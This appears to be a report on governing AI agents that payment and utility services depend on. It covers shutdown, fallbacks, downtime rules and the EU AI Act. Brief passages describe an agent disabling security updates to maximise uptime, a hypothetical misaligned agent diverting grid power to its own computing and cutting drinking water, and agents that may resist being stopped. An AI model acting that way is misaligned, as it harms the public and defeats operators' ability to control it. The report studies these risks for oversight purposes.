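# Governing load-bearing AI agents in essential services and critical infrastructure

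## What makes an AI agent load-bearing, and why switching it off can do harm

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that chooses steps and carries them out through tools, such as databases, software commands or payment interfaces, with limited human involvement. Banks, payment companies and utilities have begun to use agents in essential services, meaning those whose interruption seriously harms the public. Much of this work is marginal, and the service would continue without it. But some agents are load-bearing, which means the service depends on them. If a load-bearing agent stops and nothing takes over, payments are delayed, suspected fraud goes unexamined or a water tank runs low. Operators therefore need a substitute in place before they switch it off.

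The operator, meaning the organisation that runs the service and deploys the agent, has to be able to stop a system that misbehaves. It also has to keep the service running, often under a legal duty. These obligations rarely conflict for an ordinary office program, because the operator can switch it off and repair it later. Switching off a load-bearing agent, however, may cause an outage that the operator has a duty to prevent. Most practical experience with this problem comes from older automation, especially fraud-scoring models and industrial controllers, and only part of it applies to agents.

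### How agents differ from scoring models and controllers

In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) defines an agentic AI system by its capacity to plan and carry out complex tasks with little human involvement. Such a system has direct access to tools, so it can perform actions that a chatbot can only describe. Six cyber-security agencies from the "Five Eyes" countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) use a similar definition in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026. They add that agents pursue loosely specified goals, make long-term plans and in some cases create further agents for parts of a task. The language model at the centre of such a system produces only text. A surrounding program holds the passwords and digital keys and turns that text into a query, a transfer or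 a command.

Fraud-scoring models are much older. Davidovic and Tourpe (2026), in *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a note for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), trace AI in payments back to the 1980s, when American Express automated part of its credit authorisation with fixed "if-then" rules. In the 1990s payment companies turned to neural networks, which learn statistical patterns from past transactions. These models only estimate the fraud risk of a payment from its details. A separate rule or a member of staff decides whether the payment goes ahead.

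An agent can work out what steps a request requires. In an example from PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (2026), a fund manager in Hong Kong emails the American bank BNY at two in the morning, New York time, about a transfer that has not settled. A software agent can read the message and pull the relevant records. A scoring model could rate the transfer for fraud, but it could not work out from the email which records to fetch.

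In water supply, a simple automatic controller starts a pump when the level in a tank falls to one set point and stops it when the level reaches another. A hypothetical pump-scheduling agent would read the demand forecast, the electricity tariff and the maintenance log, plan the next day's pumping and send the plan to the control system. If a pump failed overnight, the agent might rewrite the plan and order a repair. The controller gives the same output whenever it receives the same readings, but an agent built on a language model may not, because the model samples its output from a probability distribution. For that reason, Davidovic and Tourpe would keep agents out of the final settlement of payments, where fixed rules have to apply.

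### The load-bearing test

An AI agent is load-bearing if removing it, with no replacement ready, would cause the service to fall below the level that its users or regulators require. This depends more on the agent's place in the service than on its sophistication. The time the service takes to fall below that level, *T*, is the time within which something else must take over. If a replacement takes time *F* to start, the operator has *T* − *F* to notice the problem and decide what to do. If *F* is longer than *T*, the operator cannot remove the agent, even with good reason, without the service falling below the required level. This is a working definition and has no legal standing.

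A bank chatbot that answers questions about opening hours and account balances is usually easy to rule out as load-bearing. If it is switched off, customers can still use the bank's app or telephone, and the bank can still make and receive payments. The chatbot would be load-bearing if the bank had closed its call centre and relied on the chatbot instead, because some customers would then have no way to report a stolen card when it was off.

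A fraud-alert investigator is a harder case. Suppose a scoring model raises alerts, and an agent looks up the account history for each one, then clears or holds the payment. Without the agent, the model still raises alerts, but they pile up. PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Fraud Detection to the Dollar Test* (2026) reports that fraud teams can investigate only so many payments before the money leaves. In an invented example, a bank receives 5,000 alerts a day at a steady rate, has staff who can clear 1,000 a day, and promises to resolve each alert within 24 hours. Without the agent, the queue grows by 4,000 a day. After six hours it holds 1,000 alerts, a full day's work for the staff, and alerts that arrive later will miss the deadline, so *T* is six hours. For instant payments, where money moves in seconds, *T* could be close to zero.

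For a payment-routing agent, *T* may be shorter still. Davidovic and Tourpe describe agents that could choose among correspondent banks, local partners and other channels for a cross-border payment, trigger the compliance checks and follow the payment until it settles. If no other component can pick a route, new payments stop when the agent stops. The underlying settlement systems would still work but no new payments would reach them, so an operator that monitored only those systems would see no fault.

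Whether the pump-scheduling agent is load-bearing depends on the operational technology below it, the computers and controllers that run physical equipment. If the pumps stop when they have no schedule, supply lasts only as long as the stored water. A tank with 6,000 cubic metres above its minimum level, serving a demand of 500 cubic metres an hour, lasts 12 hours. If a level controller keeps the pumps going instead, the tank never runs low and the agent is not load-bearing. The utility just pays more for electricity, because it no longer pumps at the cheapest times.

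The result can also change if the agent stays the same. A bank shortens *T* if it moves its investigators to other work after a good year, and so does a utility if it retires its old scheduling software. An operator that ran the test at launch may therefore have an outdated result.

### Shutdown and the alternatives to it

Availability is the share of time in which a service works as required. A service with 99.9% availability can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, though the law may allow more or less interruption than that. Availability is a poor goal on its own. In an example from the Five Eyes agencies, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates to avoid restarting it.

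Shutdown means ending the agent's operation completely. Containment is broader and covers any limit on what the agent can do or affect. For example, an operator might withdraw the agent's power to release payments but still let it read records. A fallback is whatever takes over the agent's work, such as fixed rules, an older system, a second model or staff. A fallback lets an operator shut the agent down and keep the service running, perhaps at lower volume or quality.

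When a check becomes unavailable and no fallback exists, the system around it either lets everything through (fails open) or blocks everything (fails closed). If a bank's fraud check fails open, stolen money leaves along with legitimate payments. If it fails closed, the bank blocks wages and rent as well as fraud. Payments therefore have no harmless default, unlike machines that can safely stop.

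A safe state is a condition in which a system can remain without causing harm. An electric saw's safe state is "off", while a water network's is closer to pumping steadily at a moderate rate. An operator who assumes that "off" is always safe will shut the network down in an emergency when it should keep pumping.

### The escalator and the process plant

Perez explains the difference with two machines. An escalator has a red button that anyone may press. The hazard is visible, the button needs no expertise, and stopping is generally safe. Perez adds, though, that an abrupt stop can throw riders off balance, and engineers use a gradual "glide stop" for ordinary halts. Hesitating to stop the machine can also do harm. At a station near Boston in February 2026, riders passed a man caught in an escalator for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped it, and he died ten days later.

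A process plant, such as a refinery or chemical works, holds material at high pressure or temperature, or in the middle of a reaction, and normal operation keeps it under control. Cutting the power or closing a valve at the wrong moment can cause the kind of accident that a shutdown is meant to prevent, such as a runaway reaction or a release of toxic gas. Engineers therefore design the shutdown sequence in advance. Operators first respond to alarms. If that fails, an automatic system of sensors, logic and valves brings the plant to a defined safe state, with relief valves and physical barriers as further protection. Plants are also commonly designed so that a loss of power or signal moves them towards the safe state. For the same reason, American workplace-safety law requires even a court order halting a dangerous operation to leave room for stopping it "in a safe and orderly manner".

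Like the plant, an agent in an essential service has work in progress when it is stopped. Perez points out that a halted agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and sent instructions, each of which someone has to close out. A payment agent may have reserved funds at one bank but not yet instructed the next. A pump agent may have drained a tank, expecting to refill it with cheap power at midnight. Customers also keep making payments and using water while the operator investigates.

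Stopping an agent also does not undo the damage it has done. In one of Perez's scenarios, a misaligned agent that controls energy allocation diverts power to its own computing and takes down the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. The plants stay down after the agent is halted, and capacity returns only over days. The scenario is hypothetical, but the dependence on desalination is real. In early September 2026, a bloom of cyanobacteria shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity, with no AI involved.

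Perez puts agents in a class of their own, separate from the plant, because their activity extends across models, tools, cloud services and other companies' systems, so halting it at one point may leave it running at another. A capable agent may also resist being stopped, unlike a chemical reaction. A plant's engineers have already written down what its safe state is, but an operator that deploys an agent has to work this out for itself.

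None of this justifies leaving a harmful agent running. An agent that is sending customers' money to criminals does more damage every minute, and shutting it down promptly may be the least bad choice even if that causes an outage. The incident record also offers more evidence of stopping too little than of stopping too much. Perez had two language models code 1,213 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found no stop in roughly 80% of them. But a database of harms from AI systems is unlikely to include outages caused by shutting one down, so it cannot settle how often a hasty stop makes matters worse.

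### How far operators have deployed such agents

In payments, Davidovic and Tourpe wrote in April 2026 that adoption "remains at an early stage". Most of the implementations they found help people find and compare products. Pilots at Visa and Mastercard go further and let agents shop and initiate payments within preset limits. These agents act for the customer, possibly without the bank's agreement, and the bank's own service doesn't depend on them. By October, major American banks were detecting and deleting unauthorised third-party agents inside customer accounts, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Crack Down on Unauthorized AI Agents Operating Inside Customer Accounts* (2026).

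A newer survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), covers finance as a whole. It was conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and published on 26 October. Jakubowski (2026), in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*, reports that 86% of firms used AI, up from 75% in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). According to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news article that relays the *Financial Times*, 80% of respondents had deployed AI agents, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy. Fewer than one firm in ten expected to let agents execute trades within a year. About 100 firms completed the survey, and the data are self-reported.

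In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit body, found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave the agents autonomy, according to the American trade publication CIO Dive. The gap between 93% and 2% probably has more to do with how the questions were worded than with where the firms are. An agent that sorts incoming email without asking has some autonomy, but few people would call it high.

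The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) is more informative here because it separates pilots from established use. Of the financial firms that responded, 52% were adopting agentic AI, but 29% were still piloting it and 23% had gone further. Four of the five most common uses of AI in general were back-office functions. All these surveys count any firm that has an agent, whether the agent summarises meetings or the firm's payments would stop without it, so the number of load-bearing agents remains unknown. The 2% figure suggests that the number is small in British finance, though an agent under close supervision can still be load-bearing if its supervisors could not do its work.

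Some reported agents are older models with a new label. Davidovic and Tourpe list Mastercard's Decision Intelligence and a Visa tool for account-to-account payments in a passage on "agentic compliance". Both assess a transaction's risk within milliseconds, and Visa's can approve, decline or flag it automatically. By the definitions above, they are scoring models with a decision rule attached, because they don't plan or choose tools. The Cambridge figure of 57% for fraud detection also counts every kind of AI, not just agents. *Agents of Change* (2026), from the trade association techUK, describes live deployments in fraud and payments, but technology suppliers, including NVIDIA, Google, Microsoft and IBM, provided case studies for it, as techUK (2026) acknowledged at the launch. A scoring model can be as load-bearing as an agent, but it leaves no half-finished plan behind when it stops. Experience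 with its failures therefore shows the effects of losing a fraud check but little about cleaning up after an agent.

The evidence is thinner for power and water. The Five Eyes agencies state in their guidance that agents "increasingly operate across critical infrastructure" and support mission-critical capabilities, but give no figures. They also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out most load-bearing work. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reports that electricity companies use AI to forecast demand and rank maintenance jobs, neither of which requires an agent, and that uneven or unauditable outputs hold back wider use. In the water sector, Water Online's *Agentic AI Takes The Next Step In Addressing The Water Sector's Challenges* describes agents as only "beginning to deliver" value.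 Utilities can still come to rely on AI before they adopt agents. A New York audit of utilities' use of AI found risk in a "growing dependency", according to a headline in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

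## Availability duties and how much interruption they allow

*T*, the time an operator has before something must take over from a stopped agent, often depends on a law or a supervisor's rule. Most of these rules predate AI agents and apply to a service whatever technology runs it. The law firm Linklaters (2026) notes that payments firms must comply with existing British and European resilience rules however they use AI, in addition to any AI-specific law. Some rules set a limit in seconds or hours, others require the operator to choose its own limit and stay within it, and others require only a tested continuity plan.

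### Limits fixed in the rules

The best-known figure, two hours, comes from the Principles for Financial Market Infrastructures, an international standard for the systems that clear, settle and record payments and securities trades. A committee of central banks (CPMI) and an organisation of securities regulators (IOSCO) published it in 2012. Under Principle 17, an infrastructure needs a continuity plan designed to get critical IT systems running again within two hours of a disruptive event. The plan should also let it complete settlement by the end of the same day, even in extreme circumstances. The requirement applies to the plan's design, so a three-hour recovery suggests a poor plan but does not automatically breach the standard.

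The Principles take legal effect through national or regional rules. The American federal version requires systemically important systems to have a plan for resuming critical operations "no later than two hours following disruptive events", as quoted in a letter to the Federal Reserve from The Clearing House (2023), which runs several large American payment systems. In July 2025 the European Central Bank aligned its oversight of major euro payment systems with the Principles, according to A&O Shearman's *Regulation (EU) 2025/1355 on oversight of systemically important payment systems* (2025). British payment system operators must "have regard for" them, according to the Bank of England's *Operational resilience*.

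Some infrastructures may be unable to recover within two hours. CPMI-IOSCO's *Implementation monitoring of PFMI* (2021) surveyed 38 infrastructures in 29 jurisdictions. Almost all of them reported plans that met the two-hour target, but the reviewers doubted it. A few did not aim for two hours even after a physical disruption. One had a back-up site exposed to the same risks as its main site, and some had only manual, paper-based alternatives for urgent transactions. The reviewers rated this a "serious issue of concern", their most serious category. They collected the answers in 2019 and 2020, before such systems used any AI agents.

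Singapore limits total yearly downtime as well as recovery time. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, allows each critical system at most four hours of unscheduled downtime in any 12-month period. A system is critical if its failure would significantly disrupt the institution's operations or its service to customers. Linklaters' *Implementation of the Technology and Cyber Risk Measures for DPT Services*, which covers the extension of the rules to cryptocurrency firms, describes a separate duty to set a recovery target of no more than four hours. The yearly limit is equivalent to about 99.95% availability. Because the 12-month period is rolling, a bank that loses three hours in March has one hour left until the following March.

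The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024) allows the least time. When a customer orders an instant payment in euros, the money must reach the payee's account within ten seconds of the payer's bank receiving the order, at any hour of any day. Euro-area banks have had to accept such payments since January 2025 and to send them since October 2025. Payment institutions, electronic money institutions and banks in the other EU countries follow during 2027. Within the ten seconds, the payer's bank has to check the order and the available funds, reserve the money and send the payment on, so an agent that takes part in those checks gets only a fraction of the time. The article on instant payments contains no yearly allowance for downtime, but it does provide for single failures by requiring the payer's bank to restore the payer's account immediately if it receives no confirmation within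 ten seconds.

The same regulation removed a check that banks could not complete in time. Banks used to compare both parties to each payment with lists of people whose assets the EU had frozen. Most of the resulting alerts were false, but staff could not clear them in seconds, so banks rejected the payments. Banks now screen their own customers at least once a day instead. Anti-money-laundering checks remain, so an agent that performs them must still meet the deadline.

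### Limits that firms choose

In Britain, banks and insurers set their own limits on disruption, called impact tolerances. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises their financial soundness, requires one for every important business service. The firm sets it at the point where further disruption would endanger the firm or, if the firm is large enough, the country's financial stability. If a firm judged that five days without a service would threaten financial stability, it would set its tolerance within five days. The tolerance must include a length of time, and the firm must consider adding another measure, such as the number or value of interrupted payments. The Financial Conduct Authority requires separate tolerances based on its own objectives, and a bank under both supervisors may plan for the stricter tolerance.

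An impact tolerance applies to each disruption separately, so a bank with a 24-hour tolerance could have ten five-hour outages in a year without exceeding it. Under Singapore's rule, which limits total downtime, the same outages would come to 50 hours, more than twelve times the limit.

British firms' resilience duties also cover internal checks that a service cannot run without. In the Prudential Regulation Authority's example, a trade needs clearance from the firm's risk department, so the resources behind that clearance must be resilient too. By the same reasoning, an agent that has to clear a payment before it leaves the bank is part of the payment service, even though customers never see it. According to the Authority's *Operational Resilience*, banks must be able to stay within their tolerances for disruption in "severe" but plausible scenarios, and market infrastructures must be able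 to do so in "extreme" ones. The Authority accepts that rapid technological change may leave a firm unable to stay within its tolerance while it makes improvements.

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority's (APRA's) *Prudential Practice Guide CPG 230 Operational Risk Management* (2026) reproduces CPS 230, a binding standard, as it has applied since July 2026. For each critical operation, the standard requires a firm to decide how long an interruption it would tolerate, how much data it could lose and what minimum service it would maintain during the interruption. The board approves these levels, and APRA can order changes or set levels itself where it finds a heightened risk or a serious weakness. A firm that exceeds a tolerance must notify APRA within 24 hours.

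Australia's default list of critical operations includes customer enquiries as well as payments and settlement. The bank chatbot that replaced a call centre would therefore probably support a critical operation there, even if it handled no payments.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers, payment firms and most other financial companies since January 2025, sets no common downtime limit. Firms must adopt continuity and recovery plans for their information technology and set their own recovery targets for each function. More detailed rules impose a two-hour maximum on central counterparties, which stand between buyers and sellers, and on securities depositories. A bank must test its plans against severe but plausible scenarios, as Advisera's *Article 25* sets out, and most firms must rehearse the switch to back-up systems, according to Springlex's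 *Article 25 Testing of the ICT business continuity plans*. A bank that relies on an agent would have to test whether the service continues when the agent stops.

### Electricity and water

The reliability standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) cover the high-voltage grid and the large power stations connected to it. They become mandatory in the United States once the federal energy regulator approves them. Their many numerical requirements concern control of the grid, not the hours a household may go without power. For example, after the sudden loss of a large generator, the responsible operator has 15 minutes to rebalance supply and demand in its area.

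Another NERC standard, EOP-008, requires grid operators to have a plan for the loss of a control centre. The plan must bring back-up functions fully into use within two hours, the same figure as in the payment standard, and manage the risk to the grid during the changeover. Losing an agent might trigger the plan if the control room could no longer monitor the grid without it, but losing one that only ranks maintenance jobs would not.

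Two EU directives cover electricity and drinking water. Both set deadlines for reporting incidents, but neither limits how long an outage can last. NIS2, on cybersecurity, requires back-ups, disaster recovery and crisis management. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive requires measures to withstand and recover from hazards such as floods, accidents and sabotage. Under NIS2, an operator must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The resilience directive also requires a first report within 24 hours, where practicable. EU countries had until July 2026 to identify the critical entities it covers, and most of its duties start ten months after a country notifies an operator that it has been identified. National law may be stricter than either directive.

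The water company with the pump-scheduling agent therefore gets no figure for *T* from these directives. It has to work one out from the water stored in its tanks, the pressure its customers need and the conditions of its national licence.

### Slow, partial and wrong service

An agent can fail without stopping, by answering too slowly, handling only some cases or making bad decisions at normal speed. The rules differ on which of these failures count.

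| Rule | Limit on interruption | Who sets the limit | Slow, partial or wrong service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle 17 | Two hours to resume; settlement by end of day | International standard | Errors and degraded service are operational risks, with no separate time limit |
| UK impact tolerances | A length of time, with optional volume or value | The firm | Reduced capacity counts if the firm's measure includes it |
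| DORA | Recovery targets for each function | Mostly the firm | Loss of data integrity can be an incident even if the service runs |
| EU instant payments | Ten seconds for each payment | EU law | A late payment fails; errors in checking the payee can lead to a refund |
| Singapore | Four hours in any 12 months for each critical system | MAS | MAS proposes to count partial and intermittent disruption expressly |
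| CPS 230 | Maximum interruption, maximum data loss, minimum service | The firm, or APRA | A drop below the minimum service level counts |
| NERC standards | Minutes or hours, depending on the function | NERC and the federal regulator | An imbalance can count while customers still have power |
| NIS2 | None | Not applicable | Loss of availability or integrity can be an incident |
| Critical Entities Resilience Directive | None | Not applicable | Significance depends on users affected, duration and area |

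Definitions of operational risk are usually broader than the time limits that accompany them. The American rules on payment and settlement systems, as the legal database Lexaris reproduces them, include the "reduction" and "deterioration" of services in the definition. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Financial Stability Standards for Securities Settlement Facilities* (2024) lists errors and delays in handling messages alongside interruptions. A system that mishandles messages for three hours has therefore suffered an operational failure, but it is less clear whether those three hours count towards a recovery time limit.

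The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) opened a consultation on its technology rules on 10 June 2026, which Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed amendments to notices on technology risk management* summarises. Banks already have to record downtime that affects their operations or customers. The proposal would make clear that partial or intermittent disruption counts towards the four-hour total, according to Rajah & Tann's *MAS Proposes Amendments to Notices on Technology Risk Management*. The change would take effect 12 months after MAS publishes the final notices.

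For an agent, the difference could be large. Suppose a payment-checking agent usually takes two seconds but slows to twelve during a busy afternoon. A monitoring system that only tests whether the agent responds would record no downtime, yet every instant payment that waited for the agent would miss the ten-second deadline. If the agent instead keeps to two seconds but clears fraudulent payments, the bank meets the deadline while its customers lose money. Uptime measures do not detect that failure, which fraud and consumer-protection rules cover.

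### Singapore's penalties for DBS

MAS made DBS, Singapore's largest bank, hold extra capital after a serious outage in November 2021. The bank breached its availability duties again in March 2023, when customers lost access to its digital services for about ten hours, as reported in The Star's *Singapore regulator says latest DBS digital outage unacceptable* (2023).

After a further disruption in May 2023, MAS raised that requirement. DBS had to multiply its risk-weighted assets for operational risk by 1.8 instead of 1.5. Regulators use risk-weighted assets to calculate how much capital a bank needs, so the higher multiplier brought DBS's additional capital to about S$1.6 billion. Unlike a fine, the measure let DBS keep the money, but the bank had to finance more of its business with shareholders' funds, which cost more than deposits.

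On 14 October 2023 the cooling system failed at a data centre that DBS shared with Citibank. omy's *MAS directed DBS and Citibank to initiate “a thorough investigation”* reports that the fault occurred during a planned upgrade and that neither bank fully restored its systems in the time allowed. Both had switched to back-up data centres, but MAS later explained that a network misconfiguration delayed DBS's recovery and connectivity problems delayed Citibank's. On 1 November MAS barred DBS for six months from making non-essential IT changes, acquiring new businesses, or reducing its network of branches and cash machines.

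These outages are relevant to AI agents because MAS held the banks responsible even though the original fault was a supplier's, and because both banks' fallbacks failed when needed. AI played no known part in the outages.

### What an agent adds to yearly downtime

A simple calculation shows how much a single agent can add. Suppose a payment service needs three components, such as an app, an account ledger and a connection to the payment network. Each is available 99.99% of the time, and they fail independently. The service works only when all three work, so the availabilities multiply:

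0.9999 × 0.9999 × 0.9999 ≈ 0.9997

A year has 8,760 hours, and the remaining 0.03% comes to about 2.6 hours of downtime.

Now the bank adds an agent with 99.5% availability that every payment has to pass through. The service's availability falls to about 99.47%, and its downtime rises to about 46 hours a year. The agent causes nearly all of that downtime, although 99.5% may look like a good figure.

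Suppose next that the bank adds a fallback that takes over successfully in 99% of the agent's outages. The service then loses the agent's function only when the agent is down (0.5% of the time) and the fallback also fails (1% of those cases). Combined availability is 99.995%, and downtime drops to about 26 minutes a year.

If MAS treated the whole chain as one critical system, 46 hours of downtime a year would far exceed its four-hour limit, while 3.1 hours would fall within it. These are long-run averages, though, so a chain that averages 3.1 hours could still exceed the limit in a bad year. The agent's 0.5% unavailability comes to 43.8 hours a year, which has to cover deliberate suspensions as well as faults. Stopping the agent for two days to investigate odd behaviour would use up all of that time.

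The figure of 3.1 hours also assumes an instant switch. If the agent's 43.8 hours came as 44 stoppages of about an hour each, and the fallback took ten minutes to start each time, switching would add about 7 hours, bringing the total to roughly 10. Even with instant switching, the total would be about 7.4 hours if one outage in ten came from a cloud service that the fallback also used. Operators that get both the agent and its fallback from the same supplier should therefore not multiply the failure rates as though they were independent.

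### Whether the duties conflict with safety

A deadline might push an operator to keep a suspect agent running, or to restart it before anyone knows what went wrong. Several of the rules leave room to avoid this. The Prudential Regulation Authority accepts that continuing a service can do more harm than suspending it, for example when the firm cannot be sure that its data are correct, and expects that impact tolerances will not force firms into inappropriate actions. Two-hour rules for securities depositories similarly let back-up systems start later if starting them would jeopardise the integrity of the securities. For attacks on market infrastructures, the National Law Review summarises international guidance that operators should use judgement in weighing timely settlement against the risk of spreading the attack.

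CPMI-IOSCO's *Cyber resilience toolkit* (September 2026) explains that an infrastructure that simply resumes within two hours of an attack may return to the vulnerable state that let the attacker in. The same could happen to a bank that restarted a misbehaving agent with its old instructions and permissions. The toolkit is voluntary, but industry has taken a similar position. In its letter to the Federal Reserve, The Clearing House argued for resuming service as quickly as possible, provided the systems were "in a trusted state".

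The limit on downtime has to include time for checking. CPMI-IOSCO reproduce a definition from the American standards agency NIST, under which the longest tolerable downtime must cover both restoring a system and verifying it. The limit usually also covers noticing the problem and deciding what to do. With a two-hour limit, a bank that needs 50 minutes to start its fallback and 40 minutes to check the accounts has 30 minutes left to notice the problem and decide. In the load-bearing test, the 40 minutes of checking belong in *F*, and an operator that leaves them out will think it has 70 minutes for noticing and deciding instead of 30.

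Many rules also accept reduced service instead of a full return to normal. CPS 230 requires firms to set a minimum level for this reduced service. CPMI-IOSCO suggest that payment systems could settle the most urgent transactions first, process some partly by hand or stay open later to finish the day's work. Grid operators may deliberately cut off some customers to prevent a wider collapse, and NERC's standards require them to plan for it. An operator could therefore stop an agent and still meet its duties if it had prepared a degraded mode, a planned way of running at lower quality or volume. Whether that mode must work without AI is a separate question under continuity law.

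Some conflict remains when the operator cannot restore a trustworthy system in time. CPMI-IOSCO describe a choice between returning to the last state known to be sound, which may take too long, and carrying on from a "less than fully trusted" point while repairs continue. Singapore's yearly limit of four hours of unscheduled downtime may be harder to reconcile with caution, because any downtime from an emergency stop would probably count towards it, however good the reason. A bank without a fallback could then use up its yearly allowance in one stop.

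Instant payments allow even less interruption, because a person cannot investigate a payment within the ten-second deadline. A bank that suspends its checking agent can reject the affected payments and restore the payers' accounts, which protects the money but denies customers the service. If it lets the payments through unchecked, it meets the deadline but accepts the fraud risk.

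## Which AI rules reach these agents

The availability duties apply to the service, whereas the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to the AI system. Its requirements depend mainly on the provider's intended use for the system. The Act has no category for agents or for systems that a service cannot do without. A load-bearing agent may therefore face detailed requirements or very few, and which it faces depends little on the harm its absence would cause.

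### How the AI Act classifies the three uses

The Act's most detailed requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, describe two ways a system can qualify as high-risk. It can be part of a regulated product that needs an outside safety assessment, or it can have a use listed in Annex III of the Act. The Annex III list matters more for agents in payments, fraud control and utilities.

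Annex III includes AI systems intended as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft guidelines, reports that the operator must also be a "critical entity" that its government has designated under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. The same agent could therefore be high-risk at a designated water company but not at a smaller one that has not been designated.

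The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives draft examples of which AI systems are high-risk. An AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network is high-risk, and so is a fire-alarm controller in a cloud data centre. A system that forecasts electricity demand is not, because other systems handle the grid's core safety functions. Some distinctions are hard to follow. A tool that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about load or shutdown, but a similar tool is not if a human operator checks its findings. A system that forecasts grid imbalances is also excluded because its link to harm is indirect, although the Commission accepts that its errors could affect the grid's stability.

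The pump-scheduling agent is harder to classify. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act's definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure endangers them. A new Article 6(1a) excludes systems that serve only non-safety aspects of matters such as performance, efficiency or automation, but Article 6(1b) overrides that exclusion for any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

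The pump agent is there to cut electricity costs, which suggests that Article 6(1a) excludes it. But if no level controller would keep the pumps running without the agent's schedule, a hospital could lose its water, and Article 6(1b) would seem to apply. On this reading, the legal question is close to the load-bearing test.

However, Recital 55, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that protect it but are not necessary for it to function. The Commission's draft applies this idea to a system that detects heavy loads on weak bridges, which it compares to an emergency button because staff can manage the bridge without it. By that logic, an agent that runs the pumps is part of the operation and not a safety component, no matter how dangerous its failure would be. The Commission published its draft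 before the July amendment, so the examples do not settle how broadly Article 6(1b) applies.

Annex III mentions fraud detection only as an exception. Point 5(b) classes AI systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores as high-risk, but excepts systems that detect financial fraud. The omnibus did not change this wording. The exception applies only to point 5(b), so other parts of the Act may still apply to fraud detection. According to the law firm William Fry, the draft guidelines treat a credit-scoring system as high-risk whatever else it does. An agent that only clears or holds suspicious payments would therefore fall outside point 5(b), but would be covered if the bank also used it to judge whether customers could repay a loan.

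The recital on credit scoring, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, describes the excepted systems more narrowly than point 5(b) does, as those "provided for by Union law" for detecting fraud. Point 5(b) does not require that Union law provide for the systems, and a recital cannot override the operative text.

Payment agents appear to fall outside Annex III. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* lists four uses under point 5, which covers access to essential services: credit scoring, decisions on public benefits, the pricing of life and health insurance, and the handling of emergency calls. None involves routing or releasing a payment. The entry on critical digital infrastructure does not cover payment agents either, because the Act takes that term from the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, which lists banking and financial market infrastructure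 as separate sectors. A data centre's fire-alarm controller can therefore be high-risk even though the agent that routes payments from the same building is not classed as high-risk.

Some of the Act's obligations still apply to agents outside the high-risk category. For example, operators must help their staff understand AI, and people must generally be told when they are dealing with an AI system. The omnibus mentions agentic AI, but only in a list of codes for the types of system an assessment body is qualified to examine.

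### Dates after the omnibus

The high-risk requirements were due to apply to Annex III systems on 2 August 2026. The omnibus moved that date to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, so utilities' agents do not have to meet the requirements yet. According to its recitals, the delay was due to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

Some agents may remain exempt after the new date. If a provider put a system into service before then, the requirements apply only once its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers further copies of the same unchanged system. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed, which may affect publicly run water services.

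This exemption suits equipment that stays the same for years. The language model inside an agent may change several times a year, and the omnibus does not specify whether replacing the model while keeping the same tools and instructions is a significant change of design. A utility that installs an agent in 2027 could lose the exemption after a few months if it is, or keep it for years if it is not.

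### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 of the Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the omnibus did not change its text. A high-risk system must achieve an "appropriate" level of all three and perform consistently throughout its life. The provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, both within it and in its surroundings. It must also resist attempts to manipulate it, such as by corrupting its training data.

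Those duties are mandatory, but providers can largely choose how to achieve robustness. Under Article 15, robustness "may" come from technical redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans". A provider could comply without any backup by reaching an appropriate level of robustness another way. The standards that would help define "appropriate" are among those delayed.

Even if a provider chose a fail-safe plan, the service might not keep running. Recital 75 describes such plans as mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its own operation when something abnormal happens. The Act also requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system can stop it. An agent controlling water pumps could meet both expectations by shutting down safely, even if the tanks then ran empty. The duty to keep water flowing has to come from the sector's own rules or the utility's licence.

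The Article 15 duties fall on the provider, which can be the utility itself. A utility that builds an agent from a purchased language model and puts it into service under its own name has to show that the whole system is robust. The omnibus requires a written agreement in which the model's supplier specifies the information and technical access it will provide. A utility also becomes the provider if it turns a ready-made system into a high-risk one. The original provider must then help, for example by disclosing known failure modes, unless it had clearly specified that customers were not to convert the system to high-risk use. A utility would need to check for such a clause before it started building.

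### The Five Eyes guidance

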